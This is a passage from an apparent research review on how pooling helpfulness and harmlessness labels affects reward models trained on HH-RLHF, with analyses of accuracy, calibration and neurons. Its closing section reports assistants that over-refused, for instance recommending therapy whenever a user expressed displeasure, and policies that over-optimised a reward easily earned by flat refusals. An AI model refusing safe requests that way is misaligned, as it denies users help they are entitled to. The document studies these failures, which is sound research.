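The first part is 0.99 for every prompt. Refusing therefore gets the higher score only if prompts like x are at least 2.7 times as common among red-teaming prompts as among helpfulness prompts. If a developer balances the two splits, the first part becomes zero and the gap falls by 0.99. A borderline request with h(x) = 0.6 in the original mix has h(x) = 0.36 in the balanced one, so the higher score moves from answering to refusing. Responses to prompts that clearly belong to one task keep their ranking, so the choice of mix should mainly affect ambiguous prompts.

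Real labels are less unanimous than this. Suppose helpfulness labels prefer complying 90% of the time and harmlessness labels prefer refusing only 65% of the time, consistent with the moderate advantage for refusals that Movva and colleagues found. At h(x) = 0.4, complying would then win 57% of comparisons, and the gap would be 0.28 instead of −0.41. Refusing would score higher only if h(x) fell below about 0.27. Weak harmlessness labels therefore make the reward model somewhat less likely to favor refusing borderline requests, but they also weaken its preference for refusing dangerous ones.

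The derivation agrees with a suggestion by Bai and colleagues that pooled models may essentially learn "to first classify the data" and then choose a score accordingly. They offered this as a possible explanation for why larger models cope better with mixed data, because a larger model may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. But the formula doesn't require two distinct steps inside the network. A model that minimises the pooled loss would behave as if it had estimated h(x), whether or not it represents the criterion anywhere.

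Bai and colleagues tested how well a simple detector could distinguish red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts. It measured how far a model's internal activations on a prompt lay from those on typical helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the best version identified the red-teaming prompt about 85% of the time without having seen any examples of red teaming, and 94% of the time after seeing ten. A reward model trains on tens of thousands of examples, so it can probably distinguish them more accurately. Some errors are unavoidable because the red-teaming data includes harmless questions, such as what noises dinosaurs made.

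The pooled models in *Distributional Preference Learning* predicted the criterion from the original prompts so well that the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. After that, a cooking question was as likely to have a harmlessness label as a helpfulness label, so the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. The paper's later measurements on pooled models therefore come from a dataset in which the criterion is better hidden than in the dataset Anthropic released.

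Guessing the criterion from the prompt works only when the type of prompt predicts the criterion. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used the relabelled data to build six training sets in which the criterion matched the type of prompt anywhere from half the time to always. They also gave the reward models the criterion that applied. Models trained on data where the two always matched, as in the original HH-RLHF, did well on new pairs that matched in the same way. Their accuracy fell to just below 55% on pairs with the opposite criterion, such as ordinary questions judged for harmlessness.

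Telling the model which criterion applies solves only part of the problem. If nobody labelled a cooking question for harmlessness, the training data doesn't show the model how to judge one that way. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of question type and criterion improved as the training data included more of them. For over-refusal, the most useful missing labels would be harmlessness judgements of safe requests that sound dangerous, since these would show the model that answering such requests does no harm.

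### Where HH-RLHF departs from the assumptions

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons for each prompt, whereas workers in HH-RLHF wrote their own messages and usually compared two replies once, under one criterion. If the theorem is applied literally, h(x) is either 0 or 1 for nearly every training prompt. Values in between arise only because a neural network treats similar prompts alike. The formula for the gap therefore depends on the model grouping prompts, but does not specify which prompts it groups. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass over the data, which gives the model little opportunity to memorise individual prompts and makes grouping more likely.

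The pairs are also an uneven sample of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem allows for uneven sampling, but it assumes that the criterion doesn't affect which responses appear. In HH-RLHF the criterion does affect this, because improved assistants from later stages wrote the replies for many of the helpful pairs but few of the harmless ones. A polished reply is therefore some evidence that the label came from the helpfulness task, and the model may use the style of a response, as well as the subject of the prompt, to predict the criterion.

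Near-duplicate responses also distort the scores. Assistants can phrase the same refusal in many ways, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such copies. In the example where the partial answer overtook complying, extra paraphrases of the refusal alone would have changed the winner.

The assumption of an unrestricted model matters even when the two criteria agree. If a model can give each response any score, a response that wins every comparison against another always scores higher. A real reward model has to produce all its scores from one set of weights, so improving the fit on common comparisons can worsen it on rare ones. Halpern and colleagues show that when reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, they can in some cases score a response below another even though every annotator preferred the first.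 A pooled reward model can therefore rank a pair wrongly even when both criteria agree on it.

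## How well does a pooled reward model judge each criterion?

If the theory is right, a pooled reward model should judge most pairs about as well as a single-criterion model, and lose accuracy mainly where the prompt doesn't show which criterion applies. Researchers test this by training helpful, harmless and pooled reward models from the same starting model and comparing them on the same pairs. The experiments all show that pooling reduces accuracy somewhat, but the size of the loss varies. The largest model tested has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the tests measure different things.

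### Changing the mix

In the earliest of these experiments, Bai and colleagues used eleven training sets, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Each set had 42,000 pairs, so no mixture benefited from more data. They trained models of seven sizes on these sets, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured accuracy separately on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

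Models trained on only one criterion scored far below 50% on the other, so they must have learned to systematically prefer replies that are worse by that other criterion. For example, helpfulness training raises the score of replies that engage with the request, and in red-teaming conversations workers often marked the more engaged reply as more harmful.

Reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both criteria, especially when the models were large. In larger models, average accuracy rose steeply once a training set with only one kind of comparison gained a few of the other, then stayed almost flat across the middle range of mixes. Smaller models changed more gradually and had a more distinct best mix. The choice of mix therefore mattered more at 13 million parameters than at 52 billion, where almost any mix near the middle gave close to the best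 average accuracy.

Fixing the total at 42,000 pairs makes pooling look slightly worse than it is, because an even mixture has only 21,000 pairs of each kind, half as many as a single-criterion model is trained on. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results implies that halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, assuming its logarithms are natural.

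They also tried keeping all the data and giving the harmless pairs more weight:

L_total = L_helpful + λ × L_harmless, with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10.

This experiment used data from the first two collection stages, about 96,000 helpful pairs and 44,000 harmless ones. If each loss is a sum over pairs, harmless pairs carry 31% of the weight at λ = 1, 48% at λ = 2, 58% at λ = 3 and 82% at λ = 10. The average of the two accuracies was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1, as expected, since it counts both criteria equally. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 7.4 points for the smallest model but only 1.5 for the largest.

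One reward model can learn two tasks without losing accuracy on either. When Bai and colleagues combined their data with comparisons of article summaries, large models trained on the combination were as accurate on each kind of pair as models trained on that kind alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes require opposite judgements of similar text, whereas good summaries and good replies to questions don't.

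The pooled models also did well on Anthropic's small hand-written evaluation of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, choosing the better response 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. In all three of the 52-billion-parameter model's confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. So pooling did not teach this model to favour evasive replies to ordinary questions, even though many of the preferred responses in the harmlessness comparisons are evasive.

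### Why one harmless model scored at chance

*Distributional Preference Learning* reports a milder failure for a model trained only on harmlessness. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained the single-criterion models for two passes over their data and the pooled model for one, so that all three had roughly the same number of training steps.

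They measured accuracy on the helpful test pairs from HH-RLHF. They also used adversarial prompts that other researchers had designed to get an assistant to comply with harmful requests by exploiting its training to be helpful. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpful pairs |
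|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmless model scored 49.5% at judging helpfulness, which is no better than chance, but it didn't rank the responses backwards as the 2022 models did. The most likely reason is that *Distributional Preference Learning* used GPT-3.5 to relabel the data, which extended the harmless labels from attacks to ordinary requests. In the original data, the harmless pairs are almost all red teaming, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate from attacks to ordinary requests, such as requests for recipes. If it has learned that the shorter or less engaged reply usually wins, it will often choose the worse recipe.

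The instructions given to GPT-3.5 probably contributed too. They listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses among the examples of harm, so GPT-3.5's harmlessness labels for ordinary requests may partly have reflected helpfulness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the underlying problem confounding, because a worker's task affected both the prompts they wrote and how they judged the answers. The relabelling weakened the link between the prompts and the judgements.

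Model size is a less convincing explanation. The 2022 models included sizes below and above 7 billion parameters, and they scored below chance at every size. Harmless models trained on the original split in 2026 also ranked ordinary answers backwards.

The pooled model in the table retained more of the benefit of training on helpful labels than of training on harmless labels. Its accuracy on helpful pairs was 81% of the way from the harmless model's to the helpful model's. On the adversarial prompts, it achieved only 56% of the harmless model's reduction. The paper attributes this to the Borda count, under which a harmful response can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to outrank a refusal.

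The 25.1% comes from prompts chosen because they set the two criteria against each other, and the relabelling made the criterion harder to infer than it is in the released data, so the figure is not a failure rate for harmful requests in general. The comparison with helpfulness is also uneven, because one column uses attacks and the other uses ordinary test pairs.

### Safe and unsafe prompts together

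The most detailed results come from Tanwar and Atanasova, who trained 54 reward models. They started from six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. They trained helpful, harmless and pooled versions of each, using three random seeds per version. Their training set of 161,000 pairs matches the full release, so harmless pairs presumably made up about 26.5% of the pooled data.

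The paper tests the models on RewardBench and two later benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 has harder questions, and a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. RM-Bench includes pairs of responses that differ in subtle errors or in style. The paper concludes that pooled models "frequently underperform" single-criterion ones, but the results on RewardBench's XSTest items suggest a different conclusion.

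| Reward model | Safe prompts, where the answer is better | Unsafe prompts, where the refusal is better | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 91.4% | 11.5% | 51.4% |
| Harmless | 5.8% | 98.7% | 52.2% |
| Pooled | 63.9% | 86.1% | 75.0% |

A reward model that always scored the answer above the refusal would get 100% on the safe prompts and 0% on the unsafe ones, averaging 50%, as would one that always favoured the refusal. The single-criterion models do barely better than this, because each has nearly the same preference whatever the prompt. Only the pooled model distinguishes between safe and unsafe requests to any useful degree. It is also the most accurate when each item counts equally, at 72%, compared with 61% for the helpful model and 41% for the harmless one.

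Tanwar and Atanasova reach the opposite conclusion because they compare the pooled model on each subset with the better single-criterion model for that subset. The pooled model is 27 points behind the helpful model on safe prompts and 13 points behind the harmless model on unsafe ones. However, no single-criterion model achieves both of the higher scores. The harmless model scores 98.7% on unsafe prompts but only 5.8% on safe ones.

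The choice of tests also affects the averages. Of the paper's eight harmlessness tests, five reward only refusals, two reward only answers and one includes both. A simple average gives the harmless model 71%, the pooled model 61% and the helpful model 31%. If we average the five refusal tests and the two answer tests separately and weight the two results equally, the pooled model leads with 63%, and the other two get 52% and 51%.

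Still, pooled models did badly on some of the refusal tests. They scored the refusal above the harmful answer for 87% of offensive requests, but for only 42% of dangerous requests and 31% of the questions in Do Not Answer, a set that assistants should decline. This may be because offensive requests look like the slurs and insults that fill the red-teaming data, while many dangerous requests are worded like ordinary practical questions. If so, misreading the prompt leads models to favor harmful answers as well as refusals of safe requests.

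Pooling lowered scores only slightly on the 17 tests of helpfulness. The helpful models averaged 51.3%, the pooled models 50.3% and the harmless models 43.9%. The largest drop from helpful to pooled was about 7 points, or two items, on an easy conversation test with only 28 items. A small drop is unsurprising because nearly three quarters of the pooled data rewards helpfulness.

### Does harmlessness training help with trick questions?

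Surprisingly, harmless models beat helpful ones on some of the helpfulness tests, mainly the adversarial parts of LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise which response follows the instruction. In the adversarial pairs, the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. For instance, it may fluently answer a slightly different question.

| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Pooled |
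|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, answers to a similar question | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| LLMBar, unhelpful output written by GPT-4 | 40.7% | 63.7% | 43.4% |
| LLMBar, trick pairs written by hand | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |

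Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive responses, but the other rows of the table point to a simpler explanation. The easy AlpacaEval pairs compare answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and the harmless models scored the weaker model's answer higher 82% of the time. They also did worse than guessing on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which test instruction-following without deceptive responses. A reward model that had become better at checking whether a response follows the instruction should have done well on both.

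The harmless models seem to have learned to penalize the features that the helpful models reward, such as length, polish and apparent effort. This fits the training data, where preferred responses in the harmless split are shorter on average than rejected ones. A model with this bias does well when a test is designed to make the wrong answer attractive, but badly when the better answer is also the more impressive one. In several rows, the helpful and harmless scores add up to nearly 100%, including 98% for answers to a similar question.

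Pooled models behaved almost the same as helpful ones on all of these tests. They didn't apply anything they learned about distrusting impressive replies in red-teaming conversations to ordinary instructions. That is a failure if the harmless models had learned a real skill, but if the harmless models had only learned the opposite bias from the helpful models, pooling lost nothing useful.

Several other low scores come from RewardBench 2, where a model must choose one response out of four, so guessing gets 25% rather than the 50% it gets on a RewardBench pair. On RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction-following, the harmless models scored 26%, and the helpful and pooled models both scored 23%. On factual accuracy, the harmless models scored 33%, the helpful models 28% and the pooled models 27%. These scores are so close to guessing that we can learn little from them about what pooling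 damages, since none of the models had learned much of either skill.

### What the retention measure adds

To measure how much behaviour survives pooling, Tanwar and Atanasova introduce a statistic called behavioural retention. They take every test item that at least one of the two single-criterion models gets right, and calculate the share of those items that the pooled model also gets right:

retention = |C_pooled ∩ (C_helpful ∪ C_harmless)| / |C_helpful ∪ C_harmless|,

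where each C is the set of items that a model gets right. Average retention was 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests, and the paper treats these low values as evidence of interference.

On many tests, though, retention is nearly the same as accuracy. When the single-criterion models rank an item's two responses in opposite order, one of the models must be right. If they disagree on nearly every item, the denominator of retention includes nearly the whole test.

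| Test | Pooled model's accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 63.9% | 0.68 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| Offensive requests | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| Dangerous requests | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| Do Not Answer | 31.2% | 0.33 |
| LLMBar, answers to a similar question | 21.4% | 0.24 |

Retention therefore compares the pooled model with an ideal that no ordinary reward model could reach. That ideal is like checking both single-criterion models against the answer key on every item and using whichever was right.

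A pooled model could have low retention even if it kept all of its helpful behaviour. Suppose pooling produced an exact copy of the helpful model. On the LLMBar pairs with answers to a similar question, the copy would get 23.5% of items right. The harmless model gets 74.3% right, so the denominator of retention is at least that large, and the copy's retention could be no higher than 0.32. The measured value of 0.24 could therefore be mostly due to the helpful model's own weakness. Retention also doesn't count items that only the pooled model gets right.

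Retention is more informative when the single-criterion models often fail on the same items. On the factual accuracy test, the pooled models had an accuracy of 27% but a retention of 0.40, so they did better on the items that at least one single-criterion model got right. A model that guessed among four responses would have a retention of about 0.25.

### Does a larger model pay a smaller price?

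Most of the 2026 models are tiny by current standards, which Tanwar and Atanasova list as a limitation of their study. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that simply extrapolating conclusions from small models to larger ones could mislead researchers. The 2026 results allow a limited check on this because each model family comes in three sizes.

In the table below, the first column of scores is the average accuracy of the two single-criterion models on their own splits, weighted by each split's share of the training data. This is roughly the accuracy a developer would get by keeping two reward models and always using the right one. The second column is the pooled model's accuracy on validation pairs from both splits.

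| Starting model | Two single-criterion models | Pooled model | Cost of pooling, in points | Pooled, safe XSTest prompts | Pooled, unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.4% | 64.4% | 6 | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.6% | 68.5% | 4 | 67.3% | 89.6% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.3% | 73.2% | 1 | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.5% | 64.9% | 5 | 62.5% | 80.5% |
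| GPT-2 medium | 71.5% | 68.2% | 3 | 59.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.9% | 64.7% | 5 | 59.7% | 88.1% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the drop from pooling shrinks from 6 points to 1 as the models grow, which agrees with the 2022 finding. GPT-2 doesn't show the same steady trend, although the pooled results for its largest model varied a lot between seeds. The quality of the starting model probably matters as well as its size, because the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model had a smaller drop than GPT-2 large, which has more parameters.

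As SmolLM2 grew, the pooled models improved much more on XSTest's unsafe prompts than on its safe ones. The share of unsafe prompts for which they scored the refusal higher rose from 70% to 98%. On dangerous requests, a separate RewardBench subset, their accuracy rose from 15% to 69%. On safe prompts that sound dangerous, it rose by only two points, and even the largest model scored the refusal higher for about a third of them. Because the requests most relevant to over-refusal are rare in the HH-RLHF validation data, pooling can make overall performance only slightly worse even when the model often errs on those requests.

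A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a pooled model judges each criterion, even if the model is larger. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports 75.3% on HH-RLHF for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, about two points above the pooled SmolLM2 model, which has less than a quarter of the parameters. The final pooled model from 2022 scored 74% on pairs from the base stage, 70% on pairs from rejection sampling and 67% on online pairs. These results come from different test sets, but they suggest that noisy labels and closely matched responses keep overall accuracy below 80%, whatever the model's size.

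The 2022 figures also make it harder to compare the two criteria directly, because almost all harmless pairs come from the base stage, where pairs were easiest to judge. A pooled model could score higher on harmless pairs for that reason alone.

Some developers working with larger models avoid pooling. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model built on Llama 3 70B and a separate safety reward model built on Llama 3 8B and trained on adversarial prompts that experts had annotated for violations. Because the two models differ in size and data, their results cannot show how much worse a pooled 70-billion-parameter model would have judged each criterion. The 52-billion-parameter models from 2022 are still the largest in these experiments that have single-criterion versions for comparison.

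*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when labels come from several groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry score leaves some error, however large or flexible the model is. The paper's lower bound on the loss includes a term that grows with the disagreement between the groups and with ρ, the smallest share of labels that any group contributes for any prompt.

If we treat the two criteria as groups, ρ is close to zero for prompts that clearly belong to one task. The disagreement term then almost vanishes, and a larger model can approach the accuracy of two single-criterion models. For an ambiguous request, like the one about the empty house next door, ρ is well above zero, and a larger model still can't satisfy both criteria if they favour different answers.

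## What happens inside a pooled reward model?

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two responses it scores higher. Policy training uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gap between them also matters, and pooled models tend to produce smaller gaps than single-criterion models.

### Smaller gaps between scores

Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between two responses' reward model scores accurately predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted and actual rates agreed closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, as people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than predicted.

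Uncertainty about the criterion should not by itself make a pooled model under-confident. If a prompt could have come from either task and 60% of the labels favour answering, a gap of 0.41 is small but predicts that rate correctly. An under-confident model has gaps smaller than the labels justify, so the pooled models probably fitted their data a little less completely. The harmless pairs themselves could also be responsible, since there is no harmless-only model in the comparison to check this against.

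Tanwar and Atanasova looked at test items that the pooled model still ranked correctly, and found that its scores clustered more tightly around zero than those of the single-criterion models, which limits the gap between any two scores. The paper concludes that pooling weakens calibration, but its evidence doesn't establish this. A small gap is accurate where the labels conflict, and the paper doesn't compare the gaps with how often people preferred each response.

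### What smaller gaps mean for the policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. This happens when reward variance is low, because the usual training methods then make only small adjustments to the policy. For a given prompt, reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses the policy might write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Halving every difference in score cuts the variance to a quarter, which multiplies this lower bound by about 1.6.

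One experiment used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement, and a copy of it that ranked responses identically but gave them scores closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on the copy improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that misranked about a third of the policy's own response pairs. The less accurate models can lose this advantage with longer training, as the policy starts to exploit their errors.

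If rewards aren't rescaled before training, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers often do rescale them, which removes any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally but not uneven shrinkage. If pooling shrinks the gaps mostly on ambiguous prompts, as the theory predicts, the policy should learn more slowly from those prompts than from ones that clearly belong to one task.

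The effect of a gap also depends on what the policy already writes. Suppose an answer and a refusal differ by 2 points. If the policy refuses half the time, the reward variance is 1, but if it refuses 1% of the time, the variance is 0.04. If a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the ranking matters.

### Removing the most active neurons

To find out where these scores come from, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the neurons of their 54 reward models. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's layers, and its activation is the number it outputs for a piece of text. For the harmless model, they averaged each neuron's activation over the harmless data and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. They did the same for the helpful model on helpful data and for the pooled model on both kinds of data. They then set the selected neurons to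 zero and reran the tests.

Removing the harmless model's neurons lowered its accuracy on the harmlessness tests by nearly 13 points on average (the paper gives 12) and raised it on the helpfulness tests by about 1 point. Removing the helpful model's neurons lowered its accuracy on the helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on the harmlessness tests by about 5. The paper concludes that each set of neurons supports its own criterion and inhibits the other.

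The results on XSTest suggest a simpler explanation.

| Reward model | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| Harmless | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Pooled | 86.1% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Removing the neurons moved the single-criterion models' accuracy towards 50%, the score for guessing. In the paper's other tests, every average change of more than ten points also moved accuracy towards guessing. The harmless model almost always scored refusals higher, so anything that weakened this preference would improve its results on safe prompts. The gains could come from damage to the model's ability to tell responses apart, so they don't show that harmless neurons suppress helpfulness. Such damage would also explain why the scores bunched more tightly around zero after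 the removal.

The size of the effect varied greatly between base models. Harmless models built on the largest SmolLM2 lost 24 points on the harmlessness tests, while those built on GPT-2 large lost nothing.

Setting a neuron to zero is also a crude intervention, because a neuron that is normally very active may never output zero. The later layers then receive input unlike any in training. A common alternative is to replace each activation with the neuron's average, which removes what the neuron conveys about a particular response but keeps its usual level. Tanwar and Atanasova tried this and rejected it because the results were unstable. For the pooled version of the largest SmolLM2, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 73% before any removal, 72% with the neurons set to their averages and 48% with them set to zero. For the pooled version of the next largest, averaging left an accuracy of only 7%, far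 worse than guessing. How much these neurons matter may therefore depend heavily on how they are removed.

### Neurons that both criteria share

About 50% of the neurons selected in either the helpful or the harmless model were selected in both. If the two sets are the same size, this means that two thirds of each set is shared. But elsewhere the paper puts the shared neurons at under 5% of all neurons, which would limit them to a third of those selected in either model, so the exact number of shared neurons is unclear.

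Randomly chosen sets overlapped by 30%. Two random tenths of a network would normally overlap by about 5%, but these random sets had the same proportion of neurons in each layer as the selected sets, which are concentrated in the later layers.

This baseline doesn't account for one likely cause of overlap. The helpful and harmless models started from the same pretrained network, and some of its neurons are probably very active on almost any text. Those neurons would appear in both sets even if neither kind of training had changed them. Comparing the sets with the most active neurons in the original network would show how much of the overlap came from pretraining.

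The next experiment removed each group of neurons from the pooled model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests | Unsafe XSTest prompts | Safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmless only | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Helpful only | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Removing the shared neurons did by far the most damage. Their greater number may explain some of this, but probably not all, since the loss on harmlessness tests was more than eight times as large as when the harmless-only neurons were removed. The shared neurons may also be more active on average, because each had to reach the top 10% in both models, and setting a more active neuron to zero is a bigger change.

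Removing the harmless-only neurons lowered accuracy on all five tests that reward only refusals, by 4 to 6 points, and raised it on both tests that reward only answers, by 6 and 10 points. These effects nearly cancel out in the average change of −1.2 points. The harmless-only neurons therefore seem to make the pooled model favour refusals a little more, which suggests that the model represents part of the harmlessness criterion separately.

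### Do the criteria compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova argue that pooling causes conflict because helpfulness and harmlessness require different behavior from the neurons they share. They tested this with activation patching, copying activations from a helpful or harmless model into the same neurons of the pooled model. They recorded +1 if both copies changed accuracy on a test in the same direction, −1 if the changes went in opposite directions, and 0 if neither copy had an effect.

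| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Specific to one criterion | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with specific | 0.00 | +0.02 |

If every copy had some effect, a score of −0.50 would mean that the helpful and harmless activations pushed the pooled model in opposite directions 75% of the time. This is more convincing because copying the two sets of activations into random neurons usually changed accuracy in the same direction. But on the helpfulness tests, the score of −0.04 would mean they pushed in opposite directions only 52% of the time, which is hardly evidence of conflict. The measure also ignores size, so a change of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of twenty points.

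An earlier study of assistants, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), supports the idea of shared neurons in larger models. Chen, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on the helpful and harmless splits. They selected the neurons whose activations changed most during training, so a neuron didn't qualify merely by being active on all text. Their training method only rescales activations, which makes it more likely that a neuron keeps the same role in both versions.

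The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar, and both were much less similar to the rankings for reasoning. Chen and colleagues then copied activations between the helpful and harmless versions of each model at about 15,000 shared neurons. In all three models, copying from the helpful version made the harmless version more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction made the helpful version safer and less helpful.

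We would expect this result if the selected neurons carry most of what each version learned. Copying 20,000 safety neurons from a safety-trained model recovered over 90% of its safety improvement in a model without that training. Copying most of the neurons that distinguish two assistants should make one behave more like the other, whether or not training on both splits together would cause interference. The study did not include a pooled model, so it could not test for that interference.

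Even if a neuron clearly had opposite effects on helpfulness and harmlessness scores, that would not show that the two criteria compete for limited space. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a response declines a request. Its activity could lower the score in a model trained on helpfulness and raise it in a model trained on harmlessness. Both criteria depend on the same information, so sharing the neuron is efficient, but they differ in how it should affect the score.

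Giving each criterion its own neurons would not remove this disagreement, because the pooled model would still produce only one score. Conflicting effects inside the network may therefore result from conflicting labels and not be a separate cause of poor performance.

The competition hypothesis can be tested by comparing models of different sizes. Larger networks have more neurons to divide between the criteria, so both the overlap and the performance lost to pooling should fall with size. The performance loss fell steadily with size in the SmolLM2 family, but Tanwar and Atanasova report only an average overlap across models, so we can't tell whether the overlap fell too.

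### Which features raise the score?

Another way to study a reward model is to look for properties of responses that predict its scores. *SEAL* did this for a 435-million-parameter model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets, and compared it with an earlier version trained on only the other three. GPT-4-turbo labelled each response for 19 features. These included the two that the model was meant to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, and others it might have learned to reward by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

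The earlier version of the model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. After training on HH-RLHF, the model scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model also rewarded refusals more, even though they are equally common among preferred and rejected responses in the data. This is consistent with the model having learned when to prefer refusals, but an average effect can't show whether it prefers them on the right prompts.

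The later model still ranked 26% of the training pairs against the human label, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of these labels may have been wrong. On pairs that both versions misranked, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that both ranked correctly.

Positive tone had a separate effect. When another language model reworded a sample of responses without changing their meaning, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of an error rose by about 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These results don't isolate the effect of pooling, because neither version was trained on only one split. Some of GPT-4-turbo's labels also changed when the researchers used a different labelling model.

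Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to compare responses, can also find features in a reward model's activations, and each feature can involve many neurons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that a score can be traced to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) used such features to build a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B. That model was more accurate on two safety datasets than the alternatives tested.

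The most relevant experiment is in *SAFER*, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025). They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, and extracted 16,384 features. They looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, and used GPT-4o to identify 32 that were strongly related to safety. The top-ranked feature was active on text that engaged in or promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

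To test whether these features mattered, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on the 5% of training pairs in which the features most strongly favoured the preferred response, then trained new reward models. The smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests fell from 92% to 72%, while its accuracy on ordinary conversation rose from 89% to 91%. When the researchers instead reversed the 5% of pairs with the largest score gaps, accuracy on conversation fell to 58%.

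So a reward model can learn to score safety much less accurately while still scoring ordinary conversation well. This is consistent with the overlap between neurons, because two features can use many of the same neurons in different combinations, and later layers can still separate them. Counting shared neurons may therefore exaggerate how much the two criteria interfere. But safety judgements matter least in ordinary conversation, and the experiment doesn't test whether the features remain separate on safe requests that sound dangerous.

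## Does pooling make the trained assistant refuse too much?

When researchers add harmlessness comparisons to helpfulness comparisons, small assistants refuse many more safe requests, along with many more dangerous ones. It is less clear that pooling causes the over-refusal, which can also come from poor labels, the choice of training prompts, or optimizing too hard for a reward that a simple refusal can earn.

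### The assistants that recommended therapy

Bai and colleagues ran into over-refusal early in their project. Many of the assistants they trained gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This made the assistants much less useful, and later versions still did it to a lesser extent.

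"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A flat refusal is probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. Helpfulness is harder to learn because every question needs a different answer.

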